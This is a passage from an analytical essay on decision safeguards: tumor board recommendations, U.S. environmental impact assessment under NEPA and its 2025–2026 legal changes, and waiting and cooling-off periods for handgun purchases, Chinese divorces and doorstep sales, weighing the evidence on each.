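Doctors seem to follow most ordinary recommendations. *The data scientist as a mainstay of the tumor board* cites a chest cancer board in Munich where doctors carried out nearly 90 percent of them. The rate may be high partly because the treating doctor sits on the board, so some recommendations will have been that doctor's own plan. How often a board changes the plan is a better measure of its influence. A few single-hospital studies found changes to the diagnosis or treatment in 20 to 50 percent of cases, though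 the new plans were not necessarily better.

Doctors carry out far fewer of the recommendations made by molecular tumor boards. In *Molecular Tumor Boards in Malignant Melanoma*, a study of 80 patients at two German centers, they carried out only 33.7 percent. The usual obstacles were early death and regulatory barriers, so the low figure does not mean that doctors disagreed with the advice. Most of the patients had metastatic cancer, and they had typically been through three lines of drug treatment before the board saw them. Patients who received the recommended drugs lived a median of 10.6 months, compared with 5.1 months for those who did not, but the second group includes people who died before treatment could start.

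Waiting for a board meeting can delay treatment. In Victoria, 28 percent of patients with non-small cell lung cancer whose cases were discussed by a board began treatment within 14 days of diagnosis, compared with 35 percent of the others. The patients discussed may have needed more tests or more complicated treatment, which would explain some of the difference. But a board can save time where specialists are scarce. Serper and colleagues describe a regional board in Pennsylvania that met by video and cut rural veterans' wait for liver cancer treatment by nearly 30 days.

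### Which cases need discussion

England's policy of sending every new patient to a board eventually filled the meetings with cases whose treatment was already clear. In 2020 the health service advised its regional cancer networks to sort patients beforehand. Those who fit an agreed standard treatment would go on the meeting's list without a full discussion, leaving more time for complicated cases. Walraven and colleagues also suggest discussing a predefined selection of patients to give each case enough time.

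Nobody can dodge a trigger that covers every patient, but it spreads the specialists' limited attention across all of them. A board with two hours for 25 patients has about five minutes for each. If 15 of them need only a minute, the other ten can have more than ten minutes each. Compulsory second opinions before surgery had a similar drawback.

Sorting cases again raises the question of who decides which are routine. In Victoria, where doctors and hospitals chose informally, patients were less likely to go before a board if they were very old, had advanced disease, lived far from the hospital or were diagnosed in a private one. More than a fifth of the patients whose cases were not discussed received no treatment, twice the share among patients whose cases were discussed. Many were probably too ill to benefit, but a doctor who wrongly thinks nothing can be done is also unlikely to bring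 the case to a board.

Written criteria are therefore safer than letting treating doctors decide whether the board reviews their own plans. But the criteria still depend on correct findings. A patient whose scan was misread may seem to fit a standard treatment, and a board that only glances at the list will not notice the error. Having a second radiologist and a second pathologist check the findings in every case, and holding the full meeting only for difficult ones, would deal with much of this risk, though it would use up some of the time that sorting saves.

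## Environmental impact assessment

In environmental impact assessment, a body that wants to approve a project usually has to publish a study of the likely damage and hear from critics before deciding. In the United States, the same agency is responsible for both the study and the decision. It consults other agencies, local governments, Native American tribes and the public on a draft of the study.

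The model for environmental impact assessment is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became American law in 1970. *Integrating climate considerations into environmental impact assessments* (Bradeen, Bookman and Chan, 2026) reports that more than 180 legal systems have such a procedure.

### The American procedure

A federal agency first screens a proposal to decide how much study it needs. The National Environmental Policy Act covers "major federal actions", which include permits for private projects as well as what the government builds itself. Each agency keeps lists of categorical exclusions, types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment and need no further study. If a proposal is not on a list, and the agency expects no significant effects or is unsure whether there will be any, it writes a short environmental assessment. The assessment leads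 either to a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or to a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

The full environmental impact statement must cover the proposal's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. For decades, regulations required the agency to circulate a draft, ask for comments and respond in the final version to any responsible opposing view. After the agency decides, opponents can ask a federal court to review the decision.

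The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes one such review in detail. In 1978 a company asked the Forest Service for a permit to run a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in Washington State. The Service circulated a draft study in 1982 but delayed the final version until 1984, while Congress considered protecting the mountain as wilderness. The study had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. It compared five levels of development, from none to a 16-lift resort for 10,500 skiers at a time, and recommended the second largest, for 8,200.

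The state's Department of Game objected to the draft, warning that the valley's mule deer herd, which it put at more than 30,000 animals, could shrink by more than half and that local businesses could lose over $3 million a year from reduced hunting. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent of the herd. It summarized the state's view in the final study, and in July 1984 a regional official approved the permit. Four groups appealed to the head of the Forest Service, lost, and went to court.

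### A duty to study the harm

A federal appeals court sided with the groups in 1987, holding that the Forest Service had to develop measures to reduce the harm before granting the permit, and to analyze the worst case if it could not get good information about the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It ruled that the act required the Service to discuss possible remedies in reasonable detail, but not to adopt any. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had properly studied and disclosed the loss.

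The Court also had a practical reason. Most of the damage to the deer and the air would come from houses and hotels on private land nearby, which only the state and county could control. If the act had required a finished plan, the Forest Service could not have acted until those governments had decided what to do.

Federal courts had separated procedure from results since the first years of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). LSU Law Center's *Major NEPA Cases* summarizes an early ruling in which the judges treated the act's environmental goals as flexible and its procedural steps as strict. Other statutes, including the Endangered Species Act, do restrict results.

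Under the 1970 act, an agency can override the findings of its study if it gives reasons. No one outside the agency has to agree that the study is right, and courts check only whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. Whether such a weak duty protects anything depends on how the study affects the people making the decision.

### How a study could change a decision

The simplest account is that officials learn from the study, which may reveal harm the agency had overlooked, or a cheaper way to avoid it, while the plan can still be changed. The Supreme Court gave this as one of the two main purposes of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). But Congress passed the act partly because agencies did not care much about the environment, and *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, asks why information should move an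 agency that does not value the environment.

Interviews with British planning officers, who decide on developers' applications, support some of this doubt. In a 1997 study of 40 decisions, only one officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without an environmental study. Another 47 percent thought the environmental study had made no difference. The remaining half thought it had not changed the decision but had helped in other ways, such as by supplying facts for the conditions attached to the permission. Environmental studies therefore seem to affect mostly how a project goes ahead, and seldom whether it does.

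Environmental impact assessment could change an agency more through the staff it requires than through the facts it produces. An agency that builds dams mainly employs civil engineers. If it must study what its dams do to fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will argue for them in meetings that no outsider attends. Legal Planet cites the book *Making Bureaucracies Think*, which found this happening at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The mechanism is plausible, and it could change even decisions that never get a full impact statement. But two agencies are a small sample. Public concern about the environment was growing in the same years, and agencies might have hired some of these people anyway. An agency could also use its new scientists mainly to write studies that stand up in court.

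The second purpose that the Supreme Court named is publicity. Opponents can learn from a published study what to object to, and other governments can learn about harm that they can prevent. The final study of Sandy Butte included criticism from the state, a local citizens' group and Friends of the Earth. It also included a suggestion that the county limit wood stoves, because smoke from new houses would push the valley's air below state standards in some weather. The regional official then made the permit depend on an agreement among the Forest Service, the state and the county about reducing the damage. This was a real concession on a problem the Service had no power to solve alone, but the objectors did not get the smaller resort or undeveloped mountain that some of them presumably wanted.

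Fear of litigation helps enforce the other three, since an agency that skips a step or ignores an objection risks losing in court. The best evidence is that agencies changed their paperwork. In 2025 the Supreme Court described "litigation-averse agencies" that took ever more time and wrote ever longer statements. The threat came from the lower courts, since the Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a challenge under the act, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

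An official who expects a lawsuit has reason to mention every possible effect, since a court can fault an omission much more easily than a poor judgment, but the longer statement that results does not necessarily lead to a better decision. The threat of a lawsuit may work better before a project reaches a full statement, because agencies sometimes reduce a project's damage to stay below the threshold for requiring one. Legal Planet points out that they may also drop useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk.

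### What studies of outcomes found

Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed a dozen studies, most of them European, of whether environmental assessment changes decisions. They concluded that it played a limited role in decisions about consent and design. Most people questioned said it had some influence, but they usually called it moderate.

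The effect on design was easier to see. In Britain, developers modified between half and two-thirds of projects, either before or after they submitted the environmental study. In one British sample, 47 percent of projects had minor changes and 11 percent had major ones. Cashmore and colleagues call most of these changes "fine tuning", such as better screening or drainage rather than a different site. A study of 18 projects in Britain, Germany and Spain found a higher rate, with changes in 95 percent of them, and the researcher for Britain rated three-quarters of the British changes as major. But different researchers judged each country, and there were only six projects in each.

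The Dutch results look better at first. Researchers collected more than 600 telephone responses about 100 projects and found a clear impact in 79 percent of them. The assessment affected the design in 52 percent and people's opinions in 68 percent.

A smaller Dutch study shows how much such figures depend on the method. The researchers counted two of ten assessments as effective, directly or indirectly, when they relied on project documents, four when they reconstructed the whole case, and six when they relied on participants' opinions. Wood and Jones noticed a similar discrepancy in their British study of 40 decisions, where officers who credited the assessment with more than a marginal influence had not mentioned that influence in their own summary reports.

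Many respondents to these surveys had a stake in the answer. An international survey in 1996 found that 69 percent of respondents considered environmental assessment very or moderately influential in decisions, but more than half of the 324 respondents belonged to the profession's international association. Cashmore and colleagues quote another researcher's comment on such findings: "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Even so, only 18 percent of respondents thought that assessment always or often avoided irreversible changes.

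No study in the review compared similar projects with and without an assessment. Researchers asked participants to imagine what would have happened without one, which people do badly. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking the kinds of influence than for measuring their size. Assessment most often changes the conditions attached to a project, then its design, then its location, and it hardly ever reverses the decision.

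Cashmore and colleagues blame much of this on what they call passive integration. In most countries, someone writes a separate report and hands it over, hoping the decision-maker will use it, while the engineers keep working. In about half the cases in one study, the design changed after the report came out, so some of the report's remedies may no longer have fit the project. British planning officers asked developers for more information in about 70 percent of cases, including many where they considered the report adequate. Even a well-meaning official can easily set aside a report that arrives late and answers the wrong questions.

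The review could not test this hypothesis, but a 2002 survey of 58 planning officers in England and Wales gives it some support. Only 28 percent said that assessment had a large influence on their decisions, while 67 percent thought that it should. If the officers meant it, they were willing to give assessment more weight, and something about the process prevented them. Cashmore and colleagues also suspect that the total effect of assessment is bigger than the studies found, because developers may not propose the worst projects and institutions may slowly change their habits.

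In Brazil, opinions of environmental impact assessment depend on what people want from it. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found that Brazil had some of the strongest rules in Latin America but few satisfied users. Businesses and their allies in government complained about the time and cost of licenses, while environmental and community activists complained that the licenses did not protect the environment. Neither group gave much credit to the officials who had improved the procedure. Hochstetler concluded that assessment brings more people into the argument over development but cannot settle it.

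Bradeen and colleagues have more recent figures from 20 large economies in Latin America and Asia, including Brazil. Seven did not require any assessment of a project's effect on the climate, and many of the others considered it only narrowly and late in the process. They also found 57 lawsuits over the climate assessment of particular projects, of which 43 were in Latin America and the Caribbean and 38 concerned fossil fuels. Their report mostly relies on summaries of the law that local firms wrote, so it is a good guide to what the rules require, but it does not measure how many projects changed because of the rules or lawsuits.

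### The argument over delay

Critics of the U.S. National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) say that it has become a way to stop projects by wearing down the people who propose them. Dobkin (2025) writes in *NEPA Narrowed* that litigation gradually widened the reviews, which made them slower and more expensive. Supporters of reform often cite individual cases, such as the Kensington gold mine in Alaska. *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, a Bloomberg Law opinion article whose writers include lawyers who represented a mining association, claims that reviews and lawsuits delayed production at the mine by 17 years.

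The Sandy Butte case took 11 years from the company's application to the Supreme Court's ruling. The draft study took four of those years. The next two overlapped with the debate in Congress over the wilderness, which would probably have delayed the resort even without a study. Almost five more passed between the regional official's decision and the final judgment. The company received its permit in 1986 but still could not build, because the Forest Service had yet to review and approve its detailed plan. Much of the delay therefore came from things other than writing the study, so attributing all 11 years to the act would overstate its effect.

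Defenders reply that most reviews are short. According to Legal Planet, the vast majority of government actions get a quicker review than the full statement, or none at all. More than 100 groups opposed a reform bill in November 2025. Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform* reports that environmental organizations call it a "persistent myth" that reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act are the main cause of delay.

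The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, and reviews 990 of them in a month each and the other ten in four years each. Ninety-nine percent of its reviews are short, but the ten long ones account for a third of the months of waiting (480 of 1,470). If those ten are the power lines and mines, they may account for nearly all of the economic cost. The share of short reviews is good evidence against the claim that the act paralyzes government in general, but it does little to answer someone who wants to build a transmission line.

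The critics' case is also incomplete, because a long review delays a project only if the project would otherwise have moved faster. A developer may also be waiting for financing, a state permit or a court case about something else. Even where the review does cause delay, judging the act requires some estimate of its benefits. In the large Dutch study, respondents judged whether the assessment had been worth the time and money. They saw a large or reasonable net benefit in 40 percent of the cases, a small one in 30 percent and none in the remaining 30 percent. These are only opinions, from a country with different courts, but they do weigh the benefits against the time and money spent. They suggest that the procedure is usually worthwhile but has no net benefit in nearly a third of cases, which is an argument for choosing more carefully which projects need the full study.

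### The law since 2025

In May 2025, the Supreme Court sided with the critics on several points in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about the Uinta Basin Railway, a proposed line for carrying crude oil in Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not examining the effects of the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the regulator to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that the appeals court should have deferred substantially to the regulator. The vote was 8 to 0, though three justices joined a separate opinion.

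The Supreme Court majority called the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). That description follows from the Sandy Butte case. The Court's deference to agencies is the larger change, and the article leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or invented a new one. The justices also weakened the sanction for a flawed study. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that an agency's approval of a project can sometimes stay in force while the agency redoes the study.

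The narrower scope may matter most when the worst harm occurs outside the proposed project. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts the Court's starting point that the review should be about the proposed action. The Court then reasoned that a separate project breaks the chain of causation between the proposal and later damage. But it is harder to treat oil as separate from a railway built to carry it. Bradeen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for projects that extract fossil fuels, burning the product accounts for 80 to 95 percent of total emissions. A study that leaves out such downstream effects can miss most of the damage, even if everything it covers is accurate.

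The American College of Environmental Lawyers published an article forecasting that agencies would write far fewer full environmental impact statements after the ruling. The article also notes that agencies may still study more than the minimum, and that courts should defer to that choice as well. The scope of a review will therefore depend more on who runs the agency.

Federal agencies also no longer share a common set of rules for environmental reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises on the National Environmental Policy Act, issued regulations in 1978 that governed every agency's reviews. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Council had no power to make binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which the regulations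 were based. The Council withdrew them the next month and confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

The statute still requires the detailed statement and the study of alternatives. But the withdrawn rules had also required agencies to seek public comment on a draft and respond to opposing views. Agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which they rewrote in the summer of 2025. Supporters say this lets each agency fit the process to its work. *NEPA Rule Sidesteps Congress and Public Input*, a statement from the scientific group The Wildlife Society, warns that reviews could become less consistent and less open.

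The Council held a public consultation on the withdrawal. It received about 108,000 submissions, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and only about 457 were unique, and it adopted its interim rule without amendment. Some people complained that the rule was due to take effect 15 days after comments closed. The Council could fairly answer that the question was whether it had the legal power to make rules, which public comments could not give it, but it had still issued the rule before consulting the public.

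Congress has been working on the act at the same time. The House passed the SPEED Act 221 to 196 on December 18, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). TechInformed reports that the bill would require reviews for fewer federal actions and revise the rules for lawsuits. Its sponsor, Bruce Westerman, said he wanted to curb "abusive litigation".

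The Senate wrote a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, whose text its sponsors released on September 30, 2026. It would impose deadlines on agencies and add categorical exclusions, according to Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Opponents would have 150 days to sue, would file directly in the appeals courts, and would face limits on who can sue and what a court can order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement On Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, said that amendments they released before the vote would make agencies consult tribes about projects that affect important cultural sites and give people longer to object to agency reports, according to The Korea Times' *Senate weighs sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections*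 (2026).

Shortening the time allowed for lawsuits would reduce delay, but it would also weaken an unsympathetic agency's main reason to take objections seriously. The deadlines would address the fault that Cashmore and colleagues identified if they make agencies study the effects while the design is still open, but if agencies still settle on a plan first and then write the study faster, the study will have even less influence.

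The Senate passed the bill in November 2026 by 62 votes to 33, as CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* reports, and sent it to the House. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, according to Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to become speaker in January 2027, had already criticized it, and his office said it "falls short".

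## Waiting and cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period requires only a delay, which is the effect that critics of environmental review complain about. Lawmakers hope that during the wait the decider will reconsider or a dangerous mood will pass.

Some laws require people to wait before they act, as when a state makes handgun buyers wait several days after buying a gun to collect it. Others let people act at once but give them a right to undo it, as when Americans have three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman.

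Doing nothing stops the act under a waiting period but lets it stand under a cooling-off period. A gun buyer who has calmed down can leave the gun at the shop, while a householder who regrets a purchase has to find the cancellation notice, write to the seller and perhaps face an argument. Because many people do nothing regardless of how they feel, a delay before the act will probably stop more acts than a right to undo them, even if the same number of people change their minds.

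A delay can also stop an act without making anyone reconsider it. If people use the time to reflect, compare prices or talk to a friend, the wait works much like a consultation. But the mood or the opportunity may also pass. A man who was furious on Saturday may lose interest by Wednesday without thinking it over, or the person he wanted to hurt may have left town. Someone who still wants to go ahead may give up because of a second trip or an extra form. Inconvenience stops good decisions as readily as bad ones, so a rule that works mainly through inconvenience makes an act rarer without improving the decision.

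### Waiting for a handgun

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) is the best-known evidence that a short delay saves lives. The paper covers every change in American states' waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. The waits typically lasted two to seven days, and 44 states (counting the District of Columbia) had one at some point. The paper compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years, adjusting for income, poverty, alcohol consumption, age and other factors.

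Luca and colleagues estimated that gun homicides were about 17 percent lower under a waiting period, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 28 percent based on the standard error. Other homicides did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched to other weapons. They calculated that the states with waiting periods in 2014 were avoiding about 750 gun homicides a year, and that the remaining states could prevent another 910 a year by adopting them.

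Several checks supported the result. Gun homicides did not fall significantly until after the laws took effect. When the researchers let each state follow its own long-term trend, the estimated fall shrank to about 12 percent but remained statistically significant. It was also smaller when they weighted all states equally. They acknowledged that they could not account for everything that might have changed differently from state to state, such as policing tactics and drug use.

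### The Brady Act

States may pass gun laws when other things are changing too. The federal Brady Act offered a better test because it imposed new rules on states that had not chosen them. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required local police to run background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, and set a five-day wait for the checks. Nineteen states got a new waiting period. The others already had one or ran an instant computer check that made it unnecessary. From this change, Luca and colleagues again estimated a 17 percent fall in gun homicides.

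All 19 states got new background checks at the same time as the waiting periods, so the fall in gun homicides might have come from refusing guns to people with criminal records. Eight other states made it possible to separate the two effects, because the act brought them new checks but no new wait. If the checks had caused the fall, gun homicides should have fallen in those states as well, but the estimated effect of the checks alone was close to zero.

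This answer is good, but it relies on a small group of states. Without controlling for background checks and the other factors, the researchers estimated that the wait had an effect of only about 10 percent in these years, and chance could explain it. The classification of states matters too. Ludwig and Cook's 2000 study of the act classified 16 states differently, and Luca and colleagues attribute their clearer result for the same years to correcting these classifications. Their classification looks more accurate because they went back to the statutes, but a finding that depends on such choices deserves some caution.

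A wait could also have saved lives by improving police screening rather than by giving buyers time to cool off. Five days give an officer time to find something that an instant search would miss. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* mentions a related benefit, time to spot a "straw purchaser", a person who buys a gun for someone legally barred from having one.

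Luca and colleagues suggest that delaying a purchase might let anger pass, outlast the opportunity for violence or deter people whose violent motives are temporary. They did not test these explanations separately, and death statistics alone cannot show whether a particular buyer reconsidered.

### Later studies of guns and suicide

The suicide result was the weaker one in the 2017 study, although suicide seems to be the stronger case for a wait because many attempts follow a sudden crisis and gunshots are so often fatal. In the main estimates, gun suicides were 7 to 11 percent lower under a waiting period, but the difference disappeared when the study adjusted for each state's own trend and for economic and demographic changes. In that version, suicides by other means rose by about 5 percent, which suggests that some people may have switched methods.

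Other researchers have found nearly the reverse pattern. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Edwards and colleagues concluded from data for 1990 to 2013 that waits reduced gun suicides, with no corresponding rise in other suicides, but did not prevent homicides. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that Arnold and Priestley (2025) found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Nearer the border, people could drive to a gun shop that would sell to them at once. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six types of gun law together, and its figures for waiting periods were compatible with no effect on suicide. The most recent estimate is also the largest, and comes from Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), who used county death records over six decades in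 *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*

| Study | Evidence | Estimated change in gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | State laws, 1970–2014 | 7–11% lower; no clear change in the strictest version |
| Edwards and colleagues | State laws, 1990–2013 | 2–7% lower |
| Arnold and Priestley | Mainly the Brady Act | About 5% lower |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | Six types of state law, from the fifth year after adoption | 2% lower (plausible range: 9% lower to 6% higher) |
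| Hadah and colleagues | County deaths, 1959–2019 | 12% lower |

The 2026 estimate needs the most care. Hadah and colleagues found that gun suicides rose 4.5 percent after states repealed their waits, as expected if waits prevent some of these deaths. But suicides by other means rose 12.6 percent, which a law about buying guns could hardly cause, so something else was probably changing in those states. Their breakdown by group is also hard to reconcile with the total. They report a fall of 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 white people, but only 0.92 per 100,000 across the whole population. White people were a majority of Americans throughout the period, so a fall that large among them would have cut the national rate by more than seven per 100,000.

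They also found that gun suicides fell further with each extra day of waiting. If this is right, it is evidence against inconvenience alone as the explanation, because a buyer makes the same two trips whether the wait is three days or ten. It cannot show whether longer waits help by giving buyers time to reflect or by letting a crisis pass.

The evidence on homicide has become less certain since 2017. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effect on gun homicides at about 1 percent, with a range from 13 percent lower to 14 percent higher. The 17 percent fall is outside that range. However, Arnold Ventures' *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes a new report highlights the latest* reports that RAND researchers who regularly review studies of gun laws rated the evidence "moderate" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides.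 Their final scheduled review, which RAND (2026) announced in January, covered 207 studies, three times as many as the first edition. In the announcement, RAND expressed more confidence in laws that require buyers to get a permit, which usually combine a delay with screening.

A wait of a few days before a gun purchase probably prevents some gun suicides, perhaps a few percent. It may also prevent homicides, but estimates of how many vary widely. A wait can do little for people who already own a gun, which limits how much it can benefit a whole state.

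### Divorce in China

On January 1, 2021, China introduced a cooling-off period for couples who agree to divorce and register it with the civil authorities. After applying, they must wait 30 days, during which either spouse can withdraw the application. They then have another 30 days to return together to collect the certificate. If they do not, the law treats them as having withdrawn, as Wang (2021) reports in *Divorces Fall by Half in China After ‘Cooling Off’ Rule Takes Effect*.

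Registered divorces in China fell to 296,000 in the first quarter of 2021. This was 72 percent below the 1.06 million registered in the previous quarter, according to ABC17 News' *Divorces fall 70% in China after government orders couples to cool off* (2021), and 52 percent below the 612,000 registered in the first quarter of 2020. But the 2020 figure was itself unusually low, probably because the first Covid lockdowns closed many offices. More than a million couples had registered a divorce in the first quarter of 2019.

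The new rule also meant that a couple who applied on New Year's Day 2021 could not have received a certificate until the end of January, so the first quarter included only about two months of divorces under the rule. The figures for the whole year are a better guide. *'Cooling-off' period credited for drop in divorces* (Cao, 2022) gives about 2.14 million registered divorces for 2021, down 43 percent from the year before. The last three quarters averaged about 615,000 each, more than twice as many as the first.

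A fall of around 40 percent is still large, but other changes may have contributed to it. Yicai Global's *Divorces Nearly Halved in China Last Year as Fewer People Wed* (2022) mentions the falling number of marriages, which leaves fewer couples who could divorce, though this would normally lower divorces slowly. Some couples had also been divorcing on paper to get around limits on buying homes. Global Times (2021) reports that many areas had begun to stop this, which would have reduced divorces even without a cooling-off period.

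Even the part of the fall that the rule caused does not show how many couples changed their minds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 couples apply and 60 return for the certificate. Of the other 40, 10 have reconciled, 10 missed the deadline because one spouse works in another city, 12 are stuck because one spouse is staying away to bargain over the apartment, and 8 have gone to court instead. The registry would record all 40 couples as having withdrawn, although only 10 had decided to stay married.

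The 12 stuck couples show how a waiting period can let one spouse block a divorce. Both spouses must appear at the end as well as at the beginning, so either can stop the divorce by doing nothing, even after agreeing to it. The spouse who still wants to leave must persuade the other, start again or sue. If that spouse is trying to get away from a violent partner, the extra month may be dangerous.

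The figures above include only registered divorces, so if the rule pushed couples into court, total divorces fell by less than registered divorces did. Measuring how many couples changed their minds would require following those who applied, to see how many reconciled, applied again, went to court or lived apart without divorcing. If the rule only postponed divorces, their number should recover in later years, although even a permanent fall could mean that some people were trapped in their marriages. Several experts told Wang in 2021 that one quarter's figures could not explain the drop.

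### Three days to cancel a doorstep sale

Hardly anyone uses the American right to cancel a doorstep sale. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the idea to a 1964 British law on buying goods by installments. Michigan passed its own version in 1965, and other states followed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, held hearings in 1971, and its rule giving customers three days to cancel most door-to-door sales took effect in 1974. A separate 1968 law gives customers three days to cancel many loans and contracts secured on their homes.

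The hearings covered how salesmen wore people down. Householders found it rude to send a visitor away and could not walk out of their own homes as they could walk out of a shop. Some sellers hid the price. In one company's script for selling cameras, the salesman described a payment of $9.97 a year, and only at the end asked the customer to send the same amount every month for 15 months instead. A buyer who added up the payments after the salesman left would have found that they came to about $150.

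A cooling-off period should let buyers act on this kind of regret, yet surveys keep finding that they seldom cancel. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something that the cooling-off rule covered. None had used it. In a second FTC survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days, whether or not they relied on the rule.

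Sovern's own survey, in 2010, found much the same. His assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35 percent said that no customer ever canceled, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. These figures are estimates from only about one in ten of the businesses called, and Sovern could not survey pure door-to-door sellers because so few were left. But the two 1981 surveys covered that trade directly and had similar results.

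Satisfaction may explain why buyers do not cancel. In the consumer survey, 78 percent said they were very satisfied, and few of the rest seem to have been unhappy within the three-day cooling-off period. Ignorance of the rule was not the main reason, since 80 percent said that, before they agreed to buy, the seller had told them they could cancel. Among dissatisfied buyers who did nothing, 27 percent said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson, an awkwardness the rule was meant to overcome. But the survey included only 28 dissatisfied buyers, too few for firm percentages.

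Almost 82 percent of the goods also arrived after the three days had passed, so those buyers could reconsider the price and the salesman's claims but not the quality of what they had bought. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people often don't realize they want to get out until it is too late (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014). But a longer period might not be enough. An Australian researcher writes in Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people who had signed a large contract for a poor educational software package were very unlikely to cancel it within ten days. He thinks people defend a choice once they have made it, which would bias the later self being consulted.

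Few cancellations could also mean that the rule has worked. Sellers who expect cancellations may drop the hard sell, leaving fewer buyers with regrets. Sovern acknowledged this possibility in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). At the FTC hearings, officials from several states reported that complaints had fallen dramatically after their legislatures passed cooling-off laws. But in Michigan, which already had such a law, only seven of the 68 people who complained to the state's consumer council about doorstep sales had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. If sellers almost never lose a sale this way, they have little reason to behave better. Many companies already allowed cancellation before the rule. Of 53 executives who knew their company's practice before 1974, 81 percent said it allowed cancellation, usually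 for more than three days. The rule therefore mattered most for the other companies, which were probably less likely to tell customers about it.

Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers mention the right aloud. Among businesses that only handed over the written notice, 53 percent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One seller said he kept silent because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to speak, so the difference may partly reflect what they sold and to whom. But if the sellers who mention the right are the honest ones, their customers should have had less to regret, and the true effect of speaking could be larger than the survey suggests. Sovern recommends that lawmakers who keep these rules require sellers to mention the right aloud.

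More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the doorstep rule had cost them little or nothing. But he warns that an ineffective rule can still do harm, because lawmakers may think they have solved the problem and stop looking for a better remedy.

### When a delay helps

A delay is most useful when the impulse is brief and the act is hard to undo. If a dangerous impulse has an even chance of passing each day, one in eight will survive a three-day wait and one in 128 will survive a week. A two-week wait would stop almost nobody else and would double the delay for every other gun buyer. Real crises do not fade this regularly, and some return, but the arithmetic shows why a short wait could provide most of the benefit. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waits of two to seven days were the most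 effective at reducing gun deaths.

Waiting helps people who need facts only if it gives them something new, such as the goods, a competing price or someone to talk to. The doorstep rule would serve buyers better if the three days began when the goods arrived. That would cost sellers more, since they would have to take back opened goods.

For people who have already made up their minds for good reasons, a waiting period is only an obstacle. Under the Chinese rule, a couple who have lived apart for five years wait as long as a couple who quarrelled last night. Someone who wants a gun because an armed former partner is threatening them waits as long as someone who wants one in a rage, and the delay may endanger the person under threat. Lawmakers could reduce this burden with exceptions, such as one for couples who can prove a long separation. But an exception for urgency is difficult, because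 people acting on impulse also feel that they cannot wait.

Requiring the decider to confirm the act once at the end of the waiting period, alone and without much trouble, gives them a real choice. If the law also requires someone else to appear, as in China, a decider who still wants to act may be unable to. When the law treats silence as consent, as in a doorstep sale, people may want to stop but never get around to it. In both cases, the number of people who go ahead is a poor guide to how many still want to.

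## Consulting Congress before using force

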